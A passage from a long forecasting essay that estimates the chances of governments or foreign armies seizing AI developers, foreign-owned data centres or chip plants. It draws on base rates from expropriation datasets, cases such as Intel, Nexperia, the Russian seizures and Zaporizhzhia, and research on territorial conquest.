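A state can also ask for shares. In August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in China. About two weeks later, Intel agreed to give the government nearly 10% of the company. The government bought the shares for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out, mostly under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories. It paid $20.47 a share, about 17% below the market price that day.

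The same month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licences. An AI developer could similarly agree to give the government a stake in the company in return for a licence.

We can judge whether a company consents freely by comparing what happens if it refuses with what would have happened if the government had never asked. If the company loses something it already had or was entitled to by refusing, the stake is coerced. If it only misses a new benefit, the stake is a bargain, even if an unattractive one. The philosopher Robert Nozick similarly distinguished threats from offers in 1969.

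By this test, Intel's consent was doubtful. It had won the grants before anyone asked for shares, so losing the grants would have left it worse off, though the government could have argued that Intel had not yet met the conditions for payment. The attack on Tan added to the pressure. Even if the deal was coerced, it was not a home takeover, because the stake is too small and Intel is not a frontier developer.

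OpenAI's talks in July 2026 about a 5% federal stake are harder to judge because the company proposed the stake itself. Weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had shown that it could take a competitor's best model off the market by letter. Even without an explicit threat, OpenAI's directors could see the value of having the government as a friendly shareholder. This is a reason to suspect coercion, but establishing it would require evidence that officials had tied the stake to releases, licences or contracts. The company's fear would not be enough if the government had done nothing to encourage it, because by that standard every gift to a powerful government would count as a seizure.

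Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal goes much further. A 50% public share would reach the threshold for a home takeover if the shares carried votes, and the proposed board seats would strengthen the government's control. Half of OpenAI would be worth about $425 billion at the valuation implied by the talks. The Treasury would not have to pay this if it collected the shares through a levy, but the owners would certainly argue in court that the levy was in effect a taking of property and that the government owed them compensation.

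Such a law would probably cover several companies, but it would still count as a home takeover because the exclusion for industry-wide rules is meant for regulation. It would need Congress as well as the president, so it is much less likely in any given year than another letter from the Commerce Department.

### Why China may not need to seize anything

The Chinese state can shape a private developer's decisions without owning much of the company. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The state values these holdings, known in China as "special management shares", for the board seat and the access to information, so the percentage owned indicates almost nothing about how much control they give.

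Chinese Communist Party rules call for a party branch in any firm with at least three party members, and company law requires firms to support the branch's activities. A 2017 law obliges organisations and citizens to help the intelligence services when asked. Companies must submit a chatbot for a security assessment before offering it to the Chinese public, which gives officials a say over releases.

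None of this proves that party officials direct research at a company such as DeepSeek. A party branch may do little more than hold meetings, and local governments often want their firms to make money and attract investors. But a Chinese developer that objected to a request from the security services would have no independent court to appeal to and probably no safe way to complain in public, whereas Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon, publish its reasons and sue.

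The Chinese state also has more power over AI developers' staff. In early 2025 the press reported that officials had advised leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. Travel limits reduce the risk that a seized laboratory would lose its best researchers. This makes a takeover easier but also less necessary.

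Beijing can also stop a company from leaving its control. In August 2020, soon after Trump had ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added recommendation algorithms to the technologies that need an export licence. Manus, a developer of AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for about $2 billion. Despite the move, Chinese regulators reviewed the sale, reportedly kept two of the founders from leaving the country, and blocked the deal in spring 2026.

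China sometimes formally takes over private companies. In 2018 regulators seized Anbang, a large insurer whose chairman was facing trial for fraud, and ran it for two years. But when Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, angered officials in 2020, they stopped the stock-market listing of his financial company, Ant Group, and he later gave up control of it without the state acquiring a majority. The state would be more likely to seize an AI developer, as it did Anbang, if the developer were close to collapse.

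A forecast should treat China separately. The thresholds in this forecast rely on shares, formal powers and legal orders, so they could go unmet even if the Chinese state got everything it wanted. Compelled access may already have happened there many times in secret, so a low count of public seizures is poor evidence that Chinese companies control their own models.

### The count for 2025 and 2026

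The main American episodes that the public knows about are as follows.

| Episode | Company's response | Why it is neither compelled access nor a home takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in Intel, August 2025 | Agreed | A chipmaker, and less than 10% of the shares |
| Defense Production Act threat to Anthropic, February 2026 | Refused | No order followed |
| Ban and designations against Anthropic, February and March 2026 | Sued | They kept the product out of government work |
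| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Obeyed, and promised closer cooperation | They made Anthropic withhold models, for 18 days |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Agreed | OpenAI withheld a model without an order |
| Talks about 5% of OpenAI, July 2026 | Proposed the stake itself | A small stake, with no order |

Companies gave way more readily when the government could delay a product than when it threatened to stop buying one. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business and went to court, but it responded to the export controls with new promises within three weeks. The sample is too small to prove a general pattern, and Anthropic also viewed the two cases differently. It thought the Pentagon's demand violated its principles, but it already favoured government testing.

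The table records no case of compelled access in two years. The methods applied earlier to the takeover record give very different estimates here, depending on the prior.

| Prior | Chance next year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 17% | 44% |
| 1 event in 10 years | 8.3% | 31% |
| 1 event in 100 years | 1.0% | 4.7% |

Another way to estimate the risk is to count threats. The government openly threatened to compel access once in two years, or 0.5 times a year. If one in ten such threats leads to an order that the developer obeys, the rate is 5% a year, or 22% over five years. One in ten is a guess. Legal doubts, rival suppliers and private settlements make an order unlikely, but officials who have been defied once may want to make their next threat believable. A reasonable range is 2% to 10% a year, or about 10% to 39% over five years.

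This estimate covers only peacetime orders that become public. It excludes the routine priority ratings that the Pentagon attaches to most of its contracts, because moving the Pentagon up the queue for a service the developer willingly sold does not meaningfully compel access. Counting these ratings would push the probability close to 100%.

### Does pressure lead to takeover?

People who expect a takeover can argue that pressure tends to escalate. A government looks weak if it backs down from a threat, so it may respond more harshly to a second refusal. The US government seized Montgomery Ward after the company defied a federal board. Officials also learn more about the companies from each dispute. Government testers who work beside a developer's staff and use its computers will know much more about running the company than officials did in 2024.

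Pressure can also weaken a company until it needs a rescue, as in jhallard's hypothetical scenario for Anthropic. Exclusion from government work reduces its revenue, and the possibility of another sudden order may frighten investors. Bove notes that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public while facing the risk that the government would switch off its models. Anthropic has not needed a rescue so far, and investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, three months after the ban.

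The opposing argument is that pressure gives the government most of what a takeover would, at much lower cost. After 18 days of export controls, officials had promises of earlier access, shared staff and computing time, while Anthropic's investors kept funding the company. If the government had owned the laboratory, it would have had to fund it and stop the researchers from leaving. The events of 2026 fit well with the Cairo Review essay's expectation that Washington would prefer such measures.

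That argument depends on the measures continuing to work and on the government having another supplier. The Pentagon could dismiss Anthropic because OpenAI was ready to replace it. If one developer got far ahead of the others and refused a demand that the government considered vital, excluding it would hurt the armed forces more than the company. Court rulings against the milder measures would also weaken the argument, although they might persuade officials to drop the demand.

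Pressure came before many of the historical takeovers, but a list of takeovers can't show how often pressure leads to one, because it leaves out disputes that ended in a contract or a quiet concession. Five of the six episodes in the first table involved frontier developers, and none led to a takeover. That is too few to estimate the rate well. If the true chance were 1 in 100 per episode, there would still be a 95% chance of seeing no takeovers in five episodes.

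At 2.5 such episodes a year, there would be 12 or 13 in five years. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of ending in takeover, the five-year risk would be about 12%. The peacetime estimate from American history was only 0.5% to 2% over five years, which would mean that fewer than 1 episode in 600 ended in takeover. The 12% figure probably overstates the risk because most of the episodes were far from a takeover, and two of the five were parts of the same dispute. But the historical estimate may be too low because it comes from a century in which the federal government rarely fought with a single company over technology it considered decisive. A peacetime estimate of 2% to 4% over five years allows for some escalation without assuming that every dispute is a step towards seizure.

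## Host governments and foreign-owned data centres

A government with a foreign-owned data centre on its territory usually has no power over the owner's headquarters, its researchers or the other copies of its models, but it does control the land, the electricity supply and the police. Since 1960, host governments have taken mines, oil fields, banks and telephone companies from foreign owners hundreds of times, which gives a much longer record than that of takeovers by the US government.

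### What the main dataset counts

Stephen Kobrin, a scholar of multinational business, began a list of expropriations in developing countries that starts in 1960. Another researcher, Minor, extended it to 1992, and *Expropriation of foreign direct investments* (Hajzler, 2012) extended it to 2006. *Covert Confiscation* (Esberg and Perlman, 2021) combined the three lists, which contain 628 acts of expropriation in 89 countries over 47 years, or about 13 a year, with a peak in the 1970s.

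One act covers every firm in a single industry that a government forces to give up property in a single year. If a government took three foreign data centres in March and two more in October, the list would show one act, or two if it waited until January to take the last two. The count therefore measures how often governments decide to expropriate, but gives little information about how much they take. A government may take only some of the firms in an industry, so the risk to any one site is lower than the count suggests.

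Kobrin sorted the acts into four types.

| Type | What the government does | Past case | Possible form at a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal expropriation | Takes the property openly, by law or decree | Venezuela nationalised a foreign-owned maker of glass containers in 2010 | A decree transfers the site to a state company |
| Intervention | Seizes the property outside the law, or lets someone else do so | 25 policemen took over an American telephone operator's offices in Côte d'Ivoire in 2003 | Security forces occupy the control room |
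| Forced sale | Threatens the owner until it sells for less than the property is worth | Bolivia bought out several energy companies after 2006 and called the sales voluntary | The state grid cuts the power until the owner sells |
| Contract renegotiation | Uses coercion to change the agreed terms | Jamaica raised levies on foreign-owned bauxite mines by 470% in 1974 | A ministry demands half of the computing time |

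Esberg and Perlman call formal expropriation "overt" and the other three types "covert". They could identify the type for 93% of the acts. Of these, 54.5% were overt and 45.5% covert. The true share of covert acts is probably higher, because a sale under threat can look like an ordinary sale.

They expected governments that answer to a strong legislature to prefer covert methods. A parliament can block a nationalisation, but a forced sale may not reach parliament until the company has agreed, and an intervention needs no vote. In 2012 Kyrgyzstan's parliament stopped an attempt to nationalise a Canadian-owned gold mine but let a commission work on a new contract that would give the state more.

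The data fit this theory fairly well. Among governments that expropriated, those facing stronger legislatures were significantly less likely to do it overtly. When Esberg and Perlman included country-years without expropriation, strong legislatures were associated with far fewer overt acts but only about 2.5 fewer covert acts per 100 country-years. The margin of error for covert acts is about 8 either way, so strong legislatures might still substantially reduce covert expropriation. The published version, Esberg and Perlman (2023), extends the data to 2014 and keeps the main conclusion that constrained governments are nearly as likely as others to expropriate covertly.

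In this forecast, a host-state taking includes forced sales and any intervention that lasts 90 days. It excludes higher taxes, so Jamaica's levy would not count. The dataset is therefore somewhat broader than this definition, which makes its rates a little too high for the forecast.

### Rates by period and by country

*Government Corruption and Foreign Direct Investment Under the Threat of Expropriation* (Hajzler and Rosborough, 2016) lists 162 acts from 1990 to 2014, 116 of them after 2006. Subtracting the 46 earlier acts from the 628 roughly divides the whole period, assuming the two lists agree for the years they share.

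| Period | Acts | Acts per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1989 | 582 | 19.4 |
| 1990–2006 | 46 | 2.7 |
| 2007–2014 | 116 | 14.5 |

States continued to expropriate between 2006 and 2014, although a forecaster writing in 2006 could easily have concluded that the practice was dying out. Hajzler and Rosborough found that expropriations became less frequent after 2010. Venezuela alone committed almost a quarter of the expropriations from 1990 to 2014, but Hajzler and Rosborough found a similar rise and fall when they excluded it.

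To estimate the risk in one country, we have to divide the number of acts by the number of countries that could have expropriated. The 89 countries on the longer list committed 628 acts in 47 years, or 15 per 100 country-years. This rate overstates the risk because the list includes only countries that expropriated something.

Hajzler and Rosborough's data show how much difference this makes. In their period, 44 developing countries expropriated and 92 did not.

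| Acts counted, 1990–2014 | Countries in the denominator | Acts per 100 country-years |
|---|---|---|
| All 162 | The 44 that expropriated | 14.7 |
| All 162 | All 136 | 4.8 |
| About 122, without Venezuela | The other 135 | 3.6 |
| About 71 in mining, petroleum and other resources | All 136 | 2.1 |
| About 18 in public utilities | All 136 | 0.5 |

Leaving out the 92 countries with no recorded seizures triples the apparent risk, but including all of them may understate it, because some had no foreign-owned mine or power company to take. Esberg and Perlman dealt with this by using only years in which a country had recorded American investment. That is still a loose test for a single industry, since a country may have American banks but no American power plants.

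Duncan (2006), in *Price or politics*, used a stricter denominator. He took the eight largest developing-country exporters of each of seven minerals, such as copper, tin and bauxite, and checked every year from 1960 to 2002 for an expropriation. He found one in 50 of the 2,408 combinations of country, mineral and year, or 2.1%.

The rate varied widely around that average. Duncan found 12 cases in the 1960s (2.1 per 100 chances), 37 in the 1970s (6.6 per 100), and only one in the next 23 years. The average would have understated the danger by two-thirds for an investor in 1971 and overstated it many times over for one in 1985.

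Duncan attributes the expropriations to high mineral prices and high mine earnings. He found no link with economic crises, and none with political crises apart from recent independence. But prices alone cannot explain why expropriations fell from 12 in the 1960s to one in the 1980s, because average mineral prices were slightly higher in the 1980s. Esberg and Perlman mention a simpler possible reason, that governments had already taken most of what there was to take.

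Both explanations suggest that foreign-owned data centres are at risk of seizure. Computing power is scarce and valuable, as copper was in the early 1970s, and companies are building large data centres in countries that have never had anything comparable.

Duncan found that democracies were more likely to expropriate, whereas Esberg and Perlman found that governments under stronger political constraints expropriated less. Definitions may explain part of the difference, because 18 of Duncan's 50 cases were tax rises that broke a contract, which are easier to get through a parliament than a nationalisation. However, Duncan got much the same results when he analysed each form of expropriation separately. Forecasters should probably not lower their estimate of expropriation risk much just because a host is a democracy.

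### The obsolescing bargain

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described how bargaining power shifts from a foreign company to its host country after the company invests, a pattern he called the obsolescing bargain. Before a company opens a mine, it can choose among several countries, and the host may know little about what the ore is worth, so the host offers low taxes and a long contract. Once the company has dug the shafts and built a railway to the port, it can't take them away. By then the host has also learned that the mine is profitable, and some of its citizens know how to run it. The first bargain becomes obsolete, and the host demands a better one.

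The theory predicts that governments will mostly take assets that cost a lot to build and need little from the owner afterwards. The sector figures fit this prediction, since resource industries and utilities accounted for a larger share of expropriations than of developing countries' output. But Hajzler and Rosborough offer another explanation. Officials negotiate directly with foreign companies in these industries, which creates opportunities for bribes, and a later government can justify a seizure by calling the old contract corrupt. In 2013 Guinea's government took over iron-mining rights from the company BSGR, alleging that it had bribed the country's previous ruler.

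Both explanations could apply to a large data centre. The developer spends tens of billions of dollars on something it can't easily move, and it usually has to negotiate land, electricity and tax terms with senior officials. If the public never sees those terms, a new government can easily say that its predecessor gave too much away.

A data centre needs more from abroad after it opens than a mine does. Its servers last three to seven years, and nearly all the best replacements come from American companies that need US government permission to export them. The owner of a data centre can therefore still offer the host government the next generation of chips, whereas a mine's owner has already provided most of what the host wants.

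In a hypothetical case, an American company plans to build a campus in five stages of 1 GW, each costing $38 billion, the Epoch AI estimate from the first section. If the host government seizes the first stage when it is a year old, it gets a site worth about $25 billion to $33 billion, assuming the whole site loses value as quickly as its servers. It also loses the other four stages, a planned investment of $152 billion. The host gains more than it loses only if it expected the taxes, jobs, rent and access to computing from those stages to be worth less than about 20 cents per dollar invested. Legal claims and damage to the host's reputation, which this calculation leaves out, would make seizure even less attractive.

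A host government has more reason to seize a data centre as construction proceeds. Once the fifth stage opens, the host could take five times as much as after the first, and the only deliveries it would forgo are replacement servers. The bargain therefore does become obsolete for a data centre, but each delivery of chips partly restores it. A host would be most tempted just after the last planned delivery.

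Dependence on foreign suppliers may not protect data centres from seizure. Telephone networks also need foreign equipment and regular upgrades, yet this has not always stopped governments from seizing them. Akhtaruzzaman, Berg and Hajzler (2017) note in *Expropriation Risk and FDI in Developing Countries* that takings of utilities and telecommunications companies have become more common. However, a government that seized a telephone network could usually buy equipment from several countries, while one that seized a data centre would have few good alternatives to American chips.

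Seizing a data centre could also deter other foreign investors. Akhtaruzzaman and colleagues compared 83 developing economies and found that a one-standard-deviation lower risk of expropriation was associated with 72% more foreign investment. This is a correlation, and countries that investors trust may attract them for other reasons too. Still, a host trying to build a new economy on foreign money could lose more from seizing a campus than the campus is worth.

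### What happens after the supplies stop

Dependence on foreign supplies deters a host government from seizing foreign-owned assets only while the supplies continue. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western sanctions cut its airlines off from aircraft parts and required foreign leasing companies to end their contracts. Russia responded by letting the airlines keep more than 400 leased aircraft worth about $10 billion. Airliners depend on foreign parts at least as much as data centres do, but Russia had already lost the supply, so it gave up little by keeping the planes. The airlines kept many of them flying by importing parts through other countries and taking parts from grounded aircraft.

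Russia then took over Western companies in several ways. In April 2023 President Vladimir Putin put the Russian power companies of Finland's Fortum and Germany's Uniper under the "temporary" management of a state agency, and that July he did the same with the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg. The foreign owners kept legal title but lost control. Other companies sold their Russian businesses under rules that became steadily harsher. By late 2024 a seller from an "unfriendly" country had to accept a discount of at least 60%, and the state collected a further 35% of the business's market value.

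Russia used both kinds of taking on the Sakhalin II gas project. In the 2000s, according to Hajzler and Rosborough, it made Shell give up assets in the project by revoking necessary licences. In 2022 Putin moved the whole project to a new Russian company by decree, and Shell lost its remaining stake of about 27.5%. The government still wanted Western investment at the time of the first, covert taking, but most of that investment had gone by the second.

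A country that fell out with Washington could keep an American-owned data centre, as Russia kept the foreign-owned planes leased to its airlines. The chips would be useful for less time than the planes, which could earn money for years, and they might stop working if their maker had fitted a licence check. Even so, the host would have little reason to give them back.

### Foreign owners in rich countries

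Kobrin's list covers only developing countries, but many foreign-owned data centres are in rich ones. Governments there have also taken foreign property, mostly when the owner came from an enemy or rival state.

The United States seized German-owned patents on a large scale in the First World War. A 1917 law created an Alien Property Custodian to hold the American assets of German owners, and an amendment in November 1918 let him sell their patents. The newly created Chemical Foundation bought more than 4,000 of them for less than $300,000 and licensed them to American firms. The Supreme Court upheld the sale in 1926. The patents were hard to use because German companies had often left out essential details, and DuPont hired German chemists to make its dyes. A host government that seized a data centre with a working model on it would have less trouble using the model, provided it could read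 the files.

More recent cases have occurred without war between the countries involved. Germany put the local businesses of Russia's Gazprom and Rosneft under state trusteeship in 2022 and later nationalised Gazprom's. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred most of TikTok's American business to new investors because a 2024 law would otherwise have banned the app.

The case closest to AI is Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to forbid Nexperia to move assets or change its management without his approval. He feared that its Chinese chief executive was shifting technology and production out of Europe. In early October an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator.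 Nexperia's European managers had asked the court to act, and the ministry supported their request.

China retaliated within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which finishes most of the company's chips. Carmakers around the world began to run short. On 19 November, after China had begun to allow shipments again, Karremans suspended his order. The court's measures stayed in force, and the court kept them in place in February 2026 when it ordered an investigation of the company. By then Wingtech had gone four months without control of Nexperia, although the Chinese factory was largely ignoring instructions from the Netherlands.

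Whether this would count as a host-state taking depends on whether the court's measures count as state action. The minister's order would not qualify by itself, because it lasted 50 days rather than the required 90 and left the company running its daily business. The court's measures lasted long enough, but the company's managers had asked for them. It seems reasonable to count a similar case involving a data centre, since courts are part of the state and the ministry backed the request, but a careful forecaster would settle this in the question's wording.

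China's retaliation quickly swayed the Dutch minister, but Wingtech did not regain control of its company. If a host government seized an American data centre, Washington could similarly retaliate by stopping chip exports. The Dutch case suggests that such pressure might soften the host's position without restoring the owner's control.

All these owners came from states on bad terms with the host, so the cases are a poor guide to the risk for American data centres in friendly countries. They are more relevant to Chinese-owned sites in Europe or the United States. A Chinese company with a large AI data centre in a Western country would face a much higher risk than the rates for developing countries imply.

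### American limits on computing abroad

Washington can also change a host's incentives by changing what it allows American companies to do there. On 16 November 2026 it introduced a rule that, according to Gulf News, requires a data centre in any country to get an American licence before selling large amounts of advanced-chip computing to a company based in China, Macau or another place that the United States embargoes. The Standard reported that on the same day the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to several Southeast Asian countries.

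The licence rule could raise or lower the risk of seizure. It makes a lawful data centre less profitable by removing some of its customers, so the host has less to gain from taking over the business. But Chinese companies that can no longer rent from licensed sites might pay more for computing from an unlicensed one. A host that had already broken with Washington could seize a site and sell to them.

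The export restrictions are more clearly a danger to owners. A Southeast Asian country that already has advanced chips but can't get more is a little like Russia in 2022, though it is on much better terms with the United States. It has less to lose by seizing the chips, especially if it thinks the restrictions are permanent.

Four days after the rule appeared, President Trump told a news conference that he would put a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries, adding that "China will take all of them, and we're not allowing that to happen." He may have meant literally that China would seize the buildings, or equally that Chinese companies would rent the computing or that China would win the business. Gulf News presented the tax threat as part of an effort to cut China off from computing power, while The Standard presented it as help for American companies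 competing with Chinese ones. Neither account mentions any intelligence about a planned seizure, so the remark is no reason to raise the estimated likelihood of one.

Such a tax would normally need an act of Congress. If it passed, American companies would build fewer sites abroad, leaving fewer to seize. But companies might also cancel later stages of campuses they had already begun, and the hosts would then lose their main reason not to seize the first stages.

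### A Gulf campus over ten years

Suppose an American company owns a large AI campus in a Gulf monarchy and wants to know how likely the government is to take it within ten years. Gulf governments' past takeovers of foreign oil holdings are relevant. Saudi Arabia acquired 25% of the oil company Aramco from its American owners in 1973, 60% by 1974 and all of it by 1980. Kuwait took full control of its main oil company in 1975. Abu Dhabi took 60% of its largest concessions and left the rest to the foreign companies. These governments paid for what they took and kept the companies on to help run the fields.

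A host could likewise insist on buying 60% of a data centre campus, keep the American company as the operator and go on ordering chips. This would count as a host-state taking if the owner sold under threat, and it would avoid much of the damage of an abrupt seizure. It would work only if Washington continued to license chip exports.

Three yearly rates cover a reasonable range. The low rate is 0.25%, half the 0.5% rate for utilities, because the host depends on American chips. The central rate is about 1%, which halves the 2.1% rate for resources for the same reason. It starts from the resource rate on the grounds that a campus worth tens of billions of dollars is as tempting as an oil field. The high rate is about 4% and assumes a wave of seizures like that of the 1970s. Duncan's rate for that decade was 6.6%, which falls to about 4% after removing tax rises in the same proportion as in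 his whole sample. The high rate isn't reduced for dependence on chips, because a wave of seizures would be most likely if the chip supply had already failed.

| Case | Yearly rate | Chance in five years | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Central | 1% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| High | 4% | 18% | 33% |

The central figure would be too high for a host that stays close to Washington, since the underlying rate includes governments such as Venezuela's. Without Venezuela, the rate for all industries falls by a quarter. The central figure could be too low for a host where a new ruler wanted to cancel his predecessor's deals.

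A steady rate of 1% a year is also unrealistic. Suppose the yearly rate is 0.25% while American chips keep arriving and 10% once they stop. The ten-year risk is 2.5% if they never stop and 40% if they stop after five years. A forecaster who sees a one in five chance of the chips stopping after five years gets an overall risk of 10%, almost the same as the central estimate. But four-fifths of that risk comes from the scenario in which the chips stop, so the owner should watch relations between the host and Washington more closely than the host's record on property rights.

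These figures cover only takings by the host government, so they exclude damage from missiles and drones, which have already hit data centres in the Gulf. They also assume that a foreign company owns the campus, which may not be true of the 5 GW campus that G42 is to build in the United Arab Emirates. If G42 owns the buildings and American companies own the servers, the servers are the only foreign property the government could take. If G42 also owns the servers and the American companies rent computing time, the government could cut them off without taking any foreign property, and this would not count as a taking in the forecast.

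## Capture by a foreign army

In this forecast, armed capture means that a foreign army holds an AI data centre or an AI chip plant for at least 30 days. The army would first have to reach the site, perhaps by fighting, whereas a host government already controls the land under a foreign-owned data centre. There is no known case of armed capture, so the closest evidence comes from the many times armies have taken land.

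### How often states still take land

*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) used a fuller list of conquest attempts than earlier research. It found that attempts to take over a whole country had become rare, but that attempts to take part of a country were far more common than earlier researchers had realised. Many scholars had thought that conquest declined sharply after 1945 and almost stopped after 1975, because states had come to accept that nobody should change borders by force.

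The clearest attempts to conquer a whole country since 1945 are North Korea's invasion of South Korea in 1950, the conquests of South Vietnam and East Timor in 1975, Iraq's annexation of Kuwait in 1990 and Russia's attack on Ukraine in 2022. That makes five in 81 years, or about 0.06 a year.

Smaller seizures happen much more often. The published counts look inconsistent because they cover different things. The largest comes from Altman's 2026 book *Taking Territory*, which the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) summarises. The others come from an earlier article by Altman, which The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reported.

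| Count | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 175 | 1918–2024 | Attempts at conquest |
| 112 | 1918–2016 | Land grabs, including owners' immediate attempts to retake what they had lost |
| 84 | 1918–2016 | Land grabs, without those 28 attempts to retake |
| 82 | 1945–2016 | The part of the 112 that dates from 1945 or later |

The magazine at one point dates the 84 from 1916, which must be a slip, because the data start in 1918. The 84 also leaves out conquests by brute force, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The 82 is a different count, which still includes owners' attempts to retake land. If those attempts made up a quarter of the total after 1945, as they did over the whole period, there were about 60 separate land grabs from 1945 to 2016.

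There were 30 land grabs from 1918 to 1944 and there have been 82 since, a rate of 1.1 a year in both periods. But the number of countries has roughly tripled since the 1920s, so the risk to any one of them has fallen.

The choice of targets has changed more. Before 1945, a state that wanted land often started a war and tried to occupy a large area. Altman found that states since then have more often taken a small area and tried to avoid a war, and that they have increasingly chosen places with few people and no garrison. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 was unusual because the peninsula had more than two million inhabitants and thousands of Ukrainian troops.

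Most land grabs do not start wars. In 28 of the 84 separate cases, the owner immediately tried to take the land back, and only some of those fights grew into wars. Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 led to war because its rulers wrongly expected Britain to accept the loss.

Altman concludes that fear of war restrains states more than respect for borders does. If he is right, international law alone gives a data centre little protection, and an owner or host that would clearly fight for it gives much more.

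### The fait accompli

Altman compares ways of taking territory to ways of stealing a wallet. A robber can kill the victim and take the wallet, which is brute force. He can threaten to shoot unless the victim hands it over, which is coercion. Or he can grab it and bet that the victim will not chase him. Political scientists call this last method a fait accompli, French for "accomplished fact".

Coercion rarely works on its own. Publicly declared threats persuaded states to give up territory only 13 times from 1918 to 2016, and only twice after 1944. A rival is therefore very unlikely to obtain a data centre just by threatening war.

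The bet in a fait accompli has a simple structure. Suppose the seizer gains V if the owner accepts the loss and loses C if the owner fights, and the owner fights with probability p. On average, the seizure pays only if

(1 − p)V > pC, or V/C > p/(1 − p).

If the owner fights one time in three, as in Altman's data, the prize needs to be worth only half of what the attacker would lose in a fight. If the owner is 95% likely to fight, the prize needs to be worth 19 times that loss.

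A large American data centre is in some ways an easy target, because it covers a small area, has few people in it, and relies on security guards rather than soldiers. But the five largest are all inland, so an invader would need to hold both the site and a route to it. The United States has nuclear weapons and would almost certainly fight for a site in Tennessee or Texas. The attacker could lose far more in such a war than it would gain from any data centre.

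Commandos might reach a site and destroy it or steal something from it, but they could hardly hold it for 30 days.

The pattern fits better where a small host has a strong neighbour, especially one that already claims some of its land. In November 1971, just before the United Arab Emirates became independent, Iran seized two small islands, the Tunbs, from one of the emirates, and it still holds them. But the Tunbs had few inhabitants and little economic value, and the Emirates and their American partners would fight much harder for a 5 GW computing campus on the mainland.

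### Few seizures are about wealth

Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that neither the material value of disputed land nor the ethnicity of its people can explain most seizures since 1945. They think the seizers often wanted to be seen taking land. Officers could win promotion or political office by seizing a small piece of disputed land, especially in countries where the military had a lot of political power. A data centre's value may therefore be a weak reason to expect a foreign army to seize it.

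Past seizures of disputed territory are weak evidence that states would often go to war over compute. An officer who seizes a disputed islet has something to show the public at home. He would gain much less from occupying a data center on land his country has never claimed, and his government would probably have to start a war first.

An objection is that valuable places may have been safe because their owners defended them. States may have wanted oil fields just as much as empty islands but thought that seizing the islands was less likely to start a war. If so, seizures for profit were rare because deterrence worked, and a state might still seize a valuable data centre that nobody was ready to defend.

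Claims to territory offer a partial answer, because a state can make a claim without sending an army. *Resources and Territorial Claims* studied South America from 1830 to 2001 and found that states were less likely to claim land with oil or minerals than land without them, even after accounting for earlier ownership and unclear colonial borders. The study concerns resources whose benefits a few groups can easily keep for themselves, and those groups may be the only people at home who want the land. Capturing a data centre could also lack broad domestic support, since most of the benefit might go to a few companies or ministries.

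However, South American governments were not competing over a technology they thought would decide the next war. A government that saw compute that way might regard it as a benefit to the whole state, and could start a war for it even though few earlier governments started one for oil or copper. The historical rate should be low but not zero.

### German plant and specialists after 1945

The Allies took a great deal of Germany's technology after defeating it, though they had not fought the war to get it. The Soviet Union dismantled perhaps a third of the industrial capacity in its occupation zone. Workers often packed the machinery badly, and some of it rusted beside railway lines before anyone could use it.

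American troops occupied Jena, home of the optical company Carl Zeiss, and took more than 80 of the company's managers and scientists west before the Soviets arrived in July 1945. In October 1946 the Soviets shipped most of the remaining machinery east, along with several hundred specialists. The group in the west rebuilt the business in Oberkochen, and its successor now makes the mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced chips.

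The Soviet rocket programme captured parts and German engineers, but nearly all the leading designers went to the Americans. The programme launched its first captured V-2, the German long-range missile, in October 1947, 29 months after Germany's surrender. A Soviet-built copy entered service in 1950. The United States took parts for about 100 V-2s and brought in more than 1,600 German specialists from many fields. Allied investigators copied huge numbers of German documents, but companies often found these hard to use without the help of someone who had done the work.

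Uranium was useful much sooner. Soviet scientists found more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany, and the physicist Yulii Khariton later recalled that it saved about a year in building the first Soviet reactor for making plutonium. The Soviet Union already had a reactor design and people who could build it, so it mainly needed the material.

AI chips would be most useful to a captor that has its own researchers, models and electricity but not enough hardware. China is in this position. A country without an AI industry would be like the companies that received German documents but could not get the German engineers.

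Delay matters more with chips than with uranium. If a server lasts three years, a delay of 29 months would use up four-fifths of its working life. Installing finished servers should take much less time than learning to launch a rocket, but even a one-year delay would use up a third. The captors in 1945 also had advantages an invader might lack, since Germany had surrendered and nobody was trying to drive them out or cut off the power.

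### Zaporizhzhia

Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine on 4 March 2022. It was the largest in Europe, with six reactors and a capacity of about 5.7 GW, roughly what the five largest American AI data centres would draw in total, including cooling. Before the war, it supplied about a fifth of Ukraine's electricity.

The plant kept supplying Ukraine with power for six months after its capture, with Ukrainian staff operating it under Russian guard. Fighting repeatedly damaged the power lines, and the last of its six reactors stopped generating in September 2022. None of them supplied the grid for at least the next three years.

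In October 2022 Russia formally transferred the plant to a new company under Rosatom, its state nuclear corporation. Many of the roughly 11,000 pre-war staff left or refused to sign Russian contracts, and the occupiers detained some of those who stayed. Rosatom had its own engineers who knew the Soviet-designed reactors well, so a lack of expertise was only part of the problem.

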